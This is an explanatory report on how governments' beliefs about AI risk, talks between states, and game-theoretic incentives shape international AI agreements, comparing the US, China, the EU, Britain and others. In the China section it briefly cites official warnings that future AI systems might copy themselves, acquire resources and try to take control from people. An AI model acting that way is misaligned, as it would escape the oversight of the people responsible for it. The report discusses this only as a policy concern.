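# How governments' perceptions of AI risk and talks between states shape international AI agreements

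## Beliefs about danger, talks between states and the agreements they lead to

International AI agreements are understandings between governments about how they will build, use or limit artificial intelligence. Most of those reached by late 2026 require little of the governments that made them. Governments disagree about how dangerous the technology is, and none is certain what the others believe or would accept.

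Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*), while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

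Trump's positions may be consistent. He told the forum that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and a president can fear that a machine will start a war while thinking that rules for AI companies would do more harm than the companies themselves. A government holds separate beliefs about each kind of harm from AI, and it may be ready to sign an agreement about one kind but not the others.

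### From a belief to a signature

In a simple account of how international agreements come about, a government judges that a technology is dangerous, learns how dangerous other governments think it is, finds terms that all of them prefer to having no deal, and signs. Whether real agreements come about this way is an open question, and most practical advice on AI diplomacy depends on the answer.

The account starts from *risk perception*, which is what a government believes about how likely and how bad a harm is. Outsiders have to infer this from statements, documents and actions, and the people in a government may disagree.

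James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), defends something close to this chain. He thinks an AI agreement would need a shared perception of the threat, then agreement among all parties that somebody must deal with it, and then a small enough number of participants. His example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders in Moscow and Washington remembered the Second World War and feared a nuclear one. Lewis thinks this common fear made a generation of arms control possible. He saw no such common ground on AI and called proposals for international agreements premature. Washington and Beijing have since set up official talks on AI, in September 2026, so part of his case is out of date, but his doubts about what anyone could usefully sign still apply.

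Efforts to reach an agreement can fail at any stage. A government may not see the danger, or may see it but wrongly assume that its rival doesn't. Two governments may share a fear but find no terms that suit both. In talks on conventional weapons, for example, Lewis says China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines agreements to restrict frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. States weighing such an agreement care about keeping their sovereignty, whether anyone can check compliance, and whether similar terms have worked before. The paper assumes that the more strongly states believe in large-scale AI risk, the less these other concerns matter to them. Fear would then lower the standard a treaty has to meet, though it wouldn't produce a treaty by itself.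 The paper also assumes that the states that sign fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. As support, it cites a 2023 statement on AI risk signed by leading AI figures from the United States and China, which is decent evidence of what those people believe but much weaker evidence of what their governments believe.

### Other explanations

Fear of AI may have little to do with why governments seek talks. When the Trump administration called for AI talks with China in the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington was worried about losing its lead, Asia Times reported. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Those commentators had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation, but Lewis offers the reverse one, that Beijing enters negotiations to hamper American progress. If relative power drives governments, states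 that are behind should ask for limits and states that are ahead should refuse them, however dangerous either thinks AI is, and they should swap positions when the lead changes.

Domestic politics can change a government's position on AI even when the evidence about risk stays the same. A 2023 US executive order required companies that build powerful AI models to share safety details with the government. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that this oversight disappeared when the administration changed, which an election explains better than any new finding about AI. Other governments therefore have to consider how long the US would keep to an agreement it signed.

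Economic interests also influence governments' positions. Trump's stated objection to AI rules in Shenzhen was that they could hamper innovation. Commercial arguments are sometimes presented as security arguments, which makes the two hard to separate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI opposed certain regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, on the grounds that they would hurt the United States in its race with China.

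The last rival explanation is *verification*, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Two frightened governments may sign nothing because neither could catch the other cheating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that countries sign safety agreements and carry on in classified programmes or through private companies. Verification may also not be enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a state could suddenly break out of an agreement that relies on verification alone and gamble on a decisive lead. Its rival would see this happening but might be unable to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore separate verification, which supplies information, from enforcement, which makes cheating less attractive. If verification is the main obstacle, agreements should mostly cover things that are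 easy to count, and the size of the danger should matter less.

These explanations overlap, because even a government that cares only about its own power acts on what it believes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its formal model of an AI race, in which whether a state prefers to race or to pause depends on how bad it believes losing control of AI would be.

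### Official and unofficial talks

*Intergovernmental dialogue*, or Track 1, means talks between officials who speak for their governments, such as the talks that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. *Track 2* means talks among experts and former officials who have no authority to commit anyone. The usual model is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onward. In *Track 1.5* talks, serving officials join the experts in a private capacity.

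Official talks and expert talks each have a weakness as a way to learn what a rival believes. Officials can make promises, but anything they say may be a bargaining position. Experts can speak more freely, but the other side has to guess whether anyone in power agrees with them. Lewis is sceptical of mixing the two and warns that outside participants risk "turning negotiations into seminars".

### Two games

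How much talks can achieve depends on what each side wants, as two small tables from game theory illustrate. In both, states A and B each choose whether to hold back on AI or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who warn that only their ranking matters.

The *prisoner's dilemma* is how they represent the view, which they reject, that a state should always race:

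| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Learning about the other side's intentions doesn't help here, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

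In the *trust game*, which theorists also call a stag hunt, joint restraint is worth more than anything a lone racer can win:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by matching B's choice. If B holds back, A gets 5 from holding back and 3 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from racing and 0 from holding back. Both states holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

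A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. Let *p* be A's estimate of that probability. A's average payoff is 5*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one third. If joint restraint were worth only 3.5, *p* would have to be above two thirds. The more two states stand to gain from joint restraint, the less they need to trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation requires *p* to be above 2, which is impossible for a probability.

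Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one payoff table to the other in three steps. They first cut the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because a hurried race makes catastrophe more likely. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, arguing that the first country to build very advanced AI might not gain lasting dominance over the others. Racing is then no longer the better choice against a rival who holds back. Finally, they raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5 to include the other benefits of cooperation. On this account, fear of a mutual race isn't enough to change the game, and governments would also have to doubt that winning brings lasting dominance. One could object that a lone racer may also lose control of its AI, a risk the first step leaves out. Including it would lower the lone racer's payoff as well, so fear of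 catastrophe would explain more of the change in the game.

Nobody has settled which game describes AI, and the answer may depend on the activity. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI systems, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The same ambiguity appears in earlier work on the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this dilemma in 1978. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he treated it as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, and argued that it can persist even when every state prefers peace.

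### What an agreement can amount to

"Agreement" covers very different things. The table runs roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Outcome | What governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Say the same thing in public | The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| Voluntary code | Endorse rules that nobody enforces | The G7's 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI |
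| Incident channel | Keep a line open for warning each other of dangerous events | The US-China channel for AI incidents, agreed in September 2026 |
| Framework convention | Accept general legal duties and leave specific limits for later | The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| Binding treaty with verification | Accept specific limits and let others check | The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which US and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites |

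The order of the rows is approximate. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 falls between the last two because it is a binding treaty with no inspection system. A channel can also have less substance than its place in the table suggests. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that when the White House announced the channel with China, it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which Bessent described in a television interview, belongs at or just below the top row.

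### Why causes are hard to show

Suppose two governments come to fear a technology and later sign something. Did the fear cause the signature?

Rival powers have negotiated limits on a dangerous technology only a few times, and the cases differ in almost every respect. Even the best-known case, nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, is hard to interpret. Lewis credits the fear left by the Cuban missile crisis for the agreements. But in the 1960s both superpowers also gained reconnaissance satellites, which let them count each other's missile launchers without permission, and the arms limits of 1972 relied on that ability. Because the fear and the means of checking emerged in the same decade, and there is no comparable case with only one of them, their effects are hard to separate.

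The public record is also incomplete, sometimes for decades. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, and officials concealed the full bargain for about 25 years. Scholars who relied on the public record during that time were therefore working from an incorrect account of the deal.

For AI, the evidence so far is mostly press statements, and these don't always match. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that after the Beijing summit of May 2026, the White House claimed Trump and Xi had agreed on points about Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. Both governments adopted the phrase "strategic stability" for their relationship, but they define it differently, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*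 notes. The September announcements on AI match more closely. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the Chinese State Council confirmed the talks and the incident channel in nearly the same words as the White House. This is good evidence that the two governments made a deal, but little evidence of why either wanted one.

CBS News describes Trump as blocking "globalist" regulation, but Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation. The first word makes this an objection to rules that come from abroad and the second an objection to strict rules from anywhere, so they suggest different things about what Trump might sign.

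The hardest problem is that governments' perceptions of danger and their interests tend to change together. In the weeks before the September deal, prominent people in technology and politics were calling for tighter AI rules, and that same summer Chinese commentators were saying that Washington feared losing its lead. Explanations based on fear of AI and on power both predict that the United States would seek talks at about that time, as it did. There is also a selection problem. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, states willing to negotiate limits would probably already share a strong belief in the danger. That is plausible, but it means that a study of negotiations alone would find frightened governments taking part whether or not fear led them to negotiate. The comparison therefore has to include governments that stayed away.

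The most useful cases are those where the explanations predict different outcomes. For example, soon after learning something new about the danger, a leading state might accept a limit that reduces its lead. Or two governments might share a fear and have workable means of inspection, but still not sign an agreement.

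## What governments say the dangers of AI are

To test whether fear leads governments to sign AI agreements, researchers need a way to measure that fear. They can read a government's laws and strategies, listen to its leaders, examine what it tells the UN, count the money and staff it gives to bodies that test AI models, or survey its officials. These methods often produce different results for the same government.

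### How to measure risk perception

Laws and strategies take effort to produce, so they are better evidence of what a government believes than a speech is. But they are also compromises, and they can stay in place after the beliefs behind them change. Governments also keep some of the most informative parts secret. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Outsiders therefore can't see the threshold, which would show fairly precisely how much hacking ability worries the US government.

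Speeches are easy to collect, but they commit governments to little. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That count includes both leaders who hope AI will help farmers and leaders who fear extinction. Leaders also choose their words for an audience. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the US as discussing limits with China while Trump rejected them in public.

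Organisers collected more than 1,500 submissions before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power and institutions to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. But a government that ranks capacity-building first might still think AI very dangerous and expect others to deal with the danger.

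Spending and staffing are harder to fake than statements, though they reflect politics as well as belief. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models with their developers' consent. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that the White House forced out CAISI's new head in April 2026, four days into the job, for having worked at the AI company Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Neither decision is good evidence of how dangerous the administration thinks AI is. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models, which could mean that Beijing isn't worried or that its ministries can't agree on who should do the job. The Asia Society thinks bureaucratic fragmentation is a large part of the reason.

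An anonymous survey of officials would probably come closest to showing what they privately believe about the dangers of AI. But those who know most about classified programmes would be the least free to answer, and a president can overrule any official. The count of speeches and the Geneva ranking cannot replace such a survey, because neither compares countries risk by risk.

A bigger problem with all these measures, except anonymous surveys, is that governments know other governments are watching. Their statements about risk are therefore evidence of what they want as well as what they believe. A government may call a rival's AI products dangerous because it wants rules for the companies that make them, or call AI safe because it wants to sell it abroad.

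### The United States

The US government's fears are clearest in the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It is almost entirely about people misusing AI: attackers breaking into government networks, hospitals and banks, and foreign adversaries stealing American technology. Once the NSA designates a "covered frontier model", the developer can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement as the basis for a licensing system. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find and fix software flaws together. The order doesn't mention biological weapons, lost jobs or *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts outside human direction in a way people cannot correct.

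The American approach to China has the same emphasis. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that, after the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. The US government is also concerned about nuclear misuse. Since April 2024, the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting for their ability to help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

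The other main American fear is falling behind China, and it is much older than the June order. In July 2025, Trump said "America is the country that started the AI race" and promised to win it, in remarks quoted by CIO Dive. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the June order, lists staying the global leader among its aims, along with protecting critical infrastructure. At a Washington summit later that month, the State Department's Jacob Helberg said that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement at the summit taking a similar position.

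The US administration apparently sees some need for rules on military AI but doesn't want AI companies to set them. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. It also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

The US government has said little about loss of control, and has mostly rejected it as a reason for new rules. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did call for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, but partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security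 Council*). The day before, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). According to the same report, he also promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, which would fit a government worried mainly about criminals.

American actions have sometimes gone further than these statements. In June 2026, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The cause was probably an export-control order, described by the Asia Society, that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because adversaries or non-state actors might get around the model's safeguards. The order was one of the harshest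 restrictions any government has placed on a frontier model, even though the administration presents itself as an enemy of burdensome regulation.

### China

Chinese leaders usually describe the danger in terms of human control. During the September 2026 visit to Washington, Xi said that AI must develop under human control. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump, by contrast, had "repeatedly dismissed fears" of a threat to humanity. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document that a national standards committee first issued in 2024, lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse and warns that future systems might copy themselves, acquire resources and try to take control from people. No comparable American document from 2025 or 2026 warns as bluntly that AI might try to take control.

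The framework is only guidance, though, and China's binding rules deal with a different danger. Regulations on generative AI from 2023 forbid content that undermines national unity or social stality, and they require security assessments for public services that could sway opinion. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who calls for AI *anquan* could be worried about a model that escapes human control, a foreign cyberattack or a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party. English translators have to pick one meaning, which can make Chinese and Western concerns look more alike or more different than they are.

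At the UN, China focuses on unequal access to AI. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the July dialogue that countries have a right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). When asked in September whether talks with Washington were enough for governing AI globally, the foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026) reports. China also seems to want a channel of its own. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization and plans to host it in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish it.

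Experts close to the Chinese government often speak more openly about loss of control than officials do. Just before the May summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* called AI safety risks "increasingly apparent" and a challenge that China and the United States share. An editorial in a party-controlled newspaper is better evidence of official thinking than a professor's essay, but an editorial published before a summit also serves to set the mood for the talks.

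### The European Union and Britain

The EU has written more of its concerns about AI into law than any other government discussed here. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents. In 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for complying with the Act. The code lists loss of control among the systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Act also covers ordinary uses that could harm people's rights, such as AI in hiring or credit scoring. It excludes military AI, largely because member states are responsible for defence.

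Economic worries have since slowed some of this. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, though its transparency rules took effect in August. In Geneva, the Commission's Roberto Viola called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, a phrase officials usually use for countries weakening their rules to attract business. The EU also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI.

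France, which convened the September Security Council meeting, described the dangers more dramatically. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them, according to a Chinese state news report on the meeting (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). France also argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that they could use to cause harm. This argument helped justify bringing AI to the Council, which deals with threats to international peace.

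Britain's position is closer than any other major government's to that of the AI companies' chief executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same meeting that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, answered, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." A year earlier, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, had told the Council in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that superintelligence was "on the horizon". Since 2023 Britain has also run a well-funded institute that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, including those that would matter for loss of control. But the institute relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, and the government also wants Britain to be a leading producer of AI, for which it published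 a national plan in January 2025.

### India, Brazil, Russia and the countries without frontier AI

Most UN members don't build frontier AI. Their governments tend to worry about being shut out of the technology, depending on foreign companies for it, or losing jobs to it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called job losses the most feared disruption from AI, but said that technology has historically changed work rather than ended it. He also said that computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest in the Global South. India subsidises computing power for its own researchers and companies. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 also mention malicious use and loss of control, but favour innovation over restraint and recommend against a new AI law for now.

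Brazil focuses more on technology companies. At the UN General Assembly in September, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva called for regulating large technology firms and AI, and warned against technologies without rules, transparency or ethical limits. Other governments have prioritized access. The presidents of Rwanda, Namibia and several other countries joined technology executives on a new AI for Good Global Commission, which said its priority was the 2.2 billion people still offline.

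Governments that take these positions may still worry about catastrophe. Some participants in an expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the UN's scientific panel had helped extend the UN's agenda beyond capacity-building to include safety. A country with little computing power can't do much about loss of control over AI, even if it takes the risk seriously, but it can bargain over access.

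In September 2025, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said that an AI race without safeguards could threaten humanity's existence, according to Torre News' *Russia cautions against AI ‘arms race’* (2025). At the September 2026 Council meeting, another Russian deputy ambassador said that keeping AI under human control came first, but that each state should decide on its own controls. Russia seems to want talks between governments without any outside authority over Russian AI.

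### The positions compared

In the table, "acted on" means a government has made a rule, run tests or reached an agreement that addresses the risk. "Stated" means officials or official texts mention the risk. "Absent" means the government's main recent AI documents do not mention it, and "unclear" means there is too little official evidence to judge.

| | Misuse | Military use | Loss of control | Accidents | Economic and social harm | Falling behind |
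|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Acted on | Acted on | Mostly absent | Acted on | Stated, for children | Acted on |
| **China** | Stated | Stated | Stated | Acted on | Acted on | Acted on |
| **European Union** | Acted on | Absent | Acted on | Acted on | Acted on | Acted on |
| **Britain** | Acted on | Stated | Acted on | Stated | Unclear | Acted on |
| **India** | Stated | Unclear | Stated | Unclear | Stated | Acted on |
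| **Russia** | Unclear | Unclear | Stated | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The accident entries for the United States and China are based on the incident channel the two countries agreed to in September. The sentences that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes from the announcement of the accompanying talks mention "risks and benefits" but name no specific risk. China's entry for military use reflects a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American entry for social harm comes from a declaration on protecting children online that G7 leaders adopted in June 2026.

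The table also doesn't distinguish strong measures from weak ones, so a voluntary 30-day preview and a binding law both count as action. But it shows where governments might find common ground. Their views are closest on misuse, where the likely culprits are criminals and terrorists, whom no government represents. They differ most on loss of control, and the government whose companies are closest to building systems that could escape human control has said the least about that risk.

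### Do governments stress the risks that cost them least?

*AI's greatest risk* (2025), an essay in the Inquirer by an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that each power defines the danger of AI in the way that suits it. Powers can do this because nobody can prove whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover, whereas nuclear blasts and climate temperatures can be measured. According to the essay, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley indispensable to any solution, European talk of trustworthy AI favours a continent that is good at writing regulations, and Chinese talk of safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance.

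Both sides of the US-China rivalry make versions of this charge against each other. The title of Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, sums up the American version. On the Chinese side, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) cites an expert who says that the United States "weaponizes AI over other countries".

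The Tsinghua essay's American example was already out of date when the essay appeared. By September 2025 the US government was playing down existential risk, while the chief executives of American companies were raising it. A theory that counts both stressing and dismissing a risk as self-interest can't be disproved by either, so it explains very little. The essay's theory would have this problem if it were defended on the grounds that playing down the risk also serves American companies by keeping regulators away.

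A more testable version is that governments stress the risks whose controls would burden others the most. Controls on frontier development would mainly affect those with the most computing power. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If this version is right, the United States should say the least about loss of control, China somewhat more, and everyone else the most. The table shows roughly this pattern for the United States, China, the EU and Britain. The theory also fits misuse, because measures against hackers and smugglers burden American developers fairly little.

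Other evidence fits the theory badly. India has a small share of the computing power, so it should be among the countries that warn most about loss of control, but it talks more about access and jobs. The theory could still hold if India fears controls that would lock latecomers out, which is plausible but is an extra assumption. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, yet it endorses its competitors' warnings.

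The United States is the best counterexample. In 2023 its government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about frontier AI and ordered developers to share safety information. American companies led the field then too, so the cost of controls can't explain why the American position changed. The 18-day shutdown is also evidence against that explanation, since it hurt an American company. But it is weaker evidence, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and a government may not mind hurting a company it is fighting with.

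Costs seem to influence what governments do about a danger once they have identified it. The June order came after months of reported debate within the administration about models that could speed up cyberattacks, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. An earlier draft asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing Politico. The final order asked for 30. The administration's concern about hacking probably did not fall that much between the two drafts. Similarly, the EU still regards the systems covered by its postponement as high-risk but gave companies longer to comply.

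Bureaucracy may also explain why the June order doesn't mention loss of control, though people who look for national strategy tend to underrate this explanation. The Asia Society notes that the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose job is defending networks, played a major role in drafting the order. An order from a cybersecurity office will probably be about cybersecurity, whatever the president thinks of superintelligence, so the omission is weaker evidence of American disbelief than it seems. Kratsios's statement at the UN is stronger evidence because the meeting was specifically about loss of control, but he rejected global controls and did not judge how likely the danger is.

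The dangers a government names are a reasonable guide to what it will discuss, but the controls it has already accepted at home are better evidence of what it might sign. By that standard, Washington and Beijing have the most room for a deal on misuse and accidents. China's warnings about machines taking control would be stronger evidence that it might sign an agreement on that danger if Beijing gave an agency the power to test AI systems for it.

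## How governments come to see a technology as dangerous

In 2025, after winning the election, Donald Trump scrapped a 2023 US rule that AI developers report safety details. In June 2026, he asked developers for an early look at their models. The election explains the first decision but not the second. He was dealing with largely the same companies and the same rival, so something between the two decisions must have made AI look more dangerous to him or to the people around him.

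### How information becomes belief

Leaders can learn of a technology's dangers through an accident or near miss, a warning from experts, a secret test, pressure from voters, or a demonstration of what the technology can do, but any of these can fail to persuade them.

An accident is concrete evidence that a technology can do harm, but people may disagree about what caused it. A government that blames careless staff is likely to replace them and keep the technology. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators. International experts largely accepted this until 1992, when they put much more weight on the reactor's design.

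Near misses are more ambiguous than disasters because nothing terrible happened. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, people judged the manager of a space mission that escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as one whose mission simply went well. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they found that a near miss makes people more cautious if they see it as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious if they see it as a disaster that the system avoided.

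Experts can warn of a danger before it does any harm, but leaders usually can't check the warning themselves. Instead, leaders look at how many experts agree, whether those experts stand to gain, and whether they can point to a measurement, as the discoverers of the ozone hole could in 1985. AI experts disagree about the risk of catastrophe, have nothing as simple to measure, and often work for the companies that build the models.

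Officials find it easier to trust tests that their own staff have run. But secret results can persuade only the people allowed to read them, and a rival government hears just a claim that it has reason to suspect. The rival can run its own tests, and if its scientists separately reach the same answer, neither government has to rely on the other's claims. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that Shanghai AI Lab has built evaluations for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark called similar to his company's.

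Voters can move a leader who doesn't share their fears, but often slowly. In October 2025, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence cited polling in which 64% of people wanted it banned at least until scientists agree it is safe, and 5% backed the status quo. The Trump administration did not change its approach. Members of the Congress elected in November 2026 want stricter AI rules, according to Juan Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), but their bills would have to survive a presidential veto.

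A demonstration settles whether something is possible, and it persuades leaders fastest when they can see what it threatens. For example, a list of unpatched flaws that AI has found in the software banks use will persuade them faster than a forecast that AI may one day help hackers, because the flaws need fixing now.

### Focusing events and rare disasters

Political scientists call a shock that pushes a problem up the agenda a *focusing event*. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or a sign of greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Birkland found that disasters changed policy most where organised specialists had proposals ready. American earthquake policy had engineers and seismologists in this role, but hurricane policy had few such specialists. Congress had argued over versions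 of an oil-spill law since the 1970s and passed one in 1990, a year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground.

In psychology experiments by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004), people who read the odds of a rare outcome gave it too much weight. People who learned the odds by sampling outcomes gave it too little, partly because many of them never came across the rare one. Leaders learn in both ways, first from a briefing that describes a catastrophe and then from time in office without one. This may be how a leader can be frightened by a briefing and relaxed a few months later.

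### Reagan in 1983 and 1984

Ronald Reagan's diary lets historians follow his thinking about nuclear war almost week by week. On 10 October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy Lawrence, Kansas. It left him "greatly depressed" (quoted in Simon Miles, *The War Scare That Wasn't*). From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staff practised moving from a conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack on the Soviet bloc.

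The National Security Archive (2013) has published Reagan's later diary entries. On 16 November he and Secretary of State George Shultz discussed a "pipe line outside the bureaucracy" to Moscow. Two days later he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. In the same entry he called a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war a "most sobering experience". On 16 January 1984 he told a television audience that the two countries' foremost common interest was to avoid war and reduce arms. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally.

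The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the film, the briefing and the exercise led Reagan to reverse his policy. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* gives a similar account, but wrongly places his first briefing on the war plans at about the time of Able Archer. His first full briefing was in February 1982 and included a forecast of up to 80 million American losses, according to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. Thirteen months later, he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", so the forecast alone evidently didn't soften his tone. The second briefing may have affected him more because he had just seen the film, but his diary isn't enough to prove it.

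Reagan may also have wanted talks before Able Archer. Miles notes that the "evil empire" speech called for cutting nuclear arsenals and one day eliminating them. Jack Matlock, who helped write the January speech, recalled that the White House recruited him in 1983, before the exercise, to plan for negotiations. By January, the first new American missiles had reached Europe, an election was ten months away, and Reagan said the United States was in its strongest position in years to deal with Moscow. He may therefore have sought talks because he felt strong rather than because he was frightened.

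Miles doubts that Soviet leaders were scared at all. He found in East German and Czechoslovak archives that the Soviet system for detecting a surprise attack was still a research project in 1983. Most accounts of panic in Moscow go back to a single source, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain. Miles's doubts matter less for explaining Reagan, who acted on what he believed, and Miles accepts that some people in the West may have believed the Soviets were scared.

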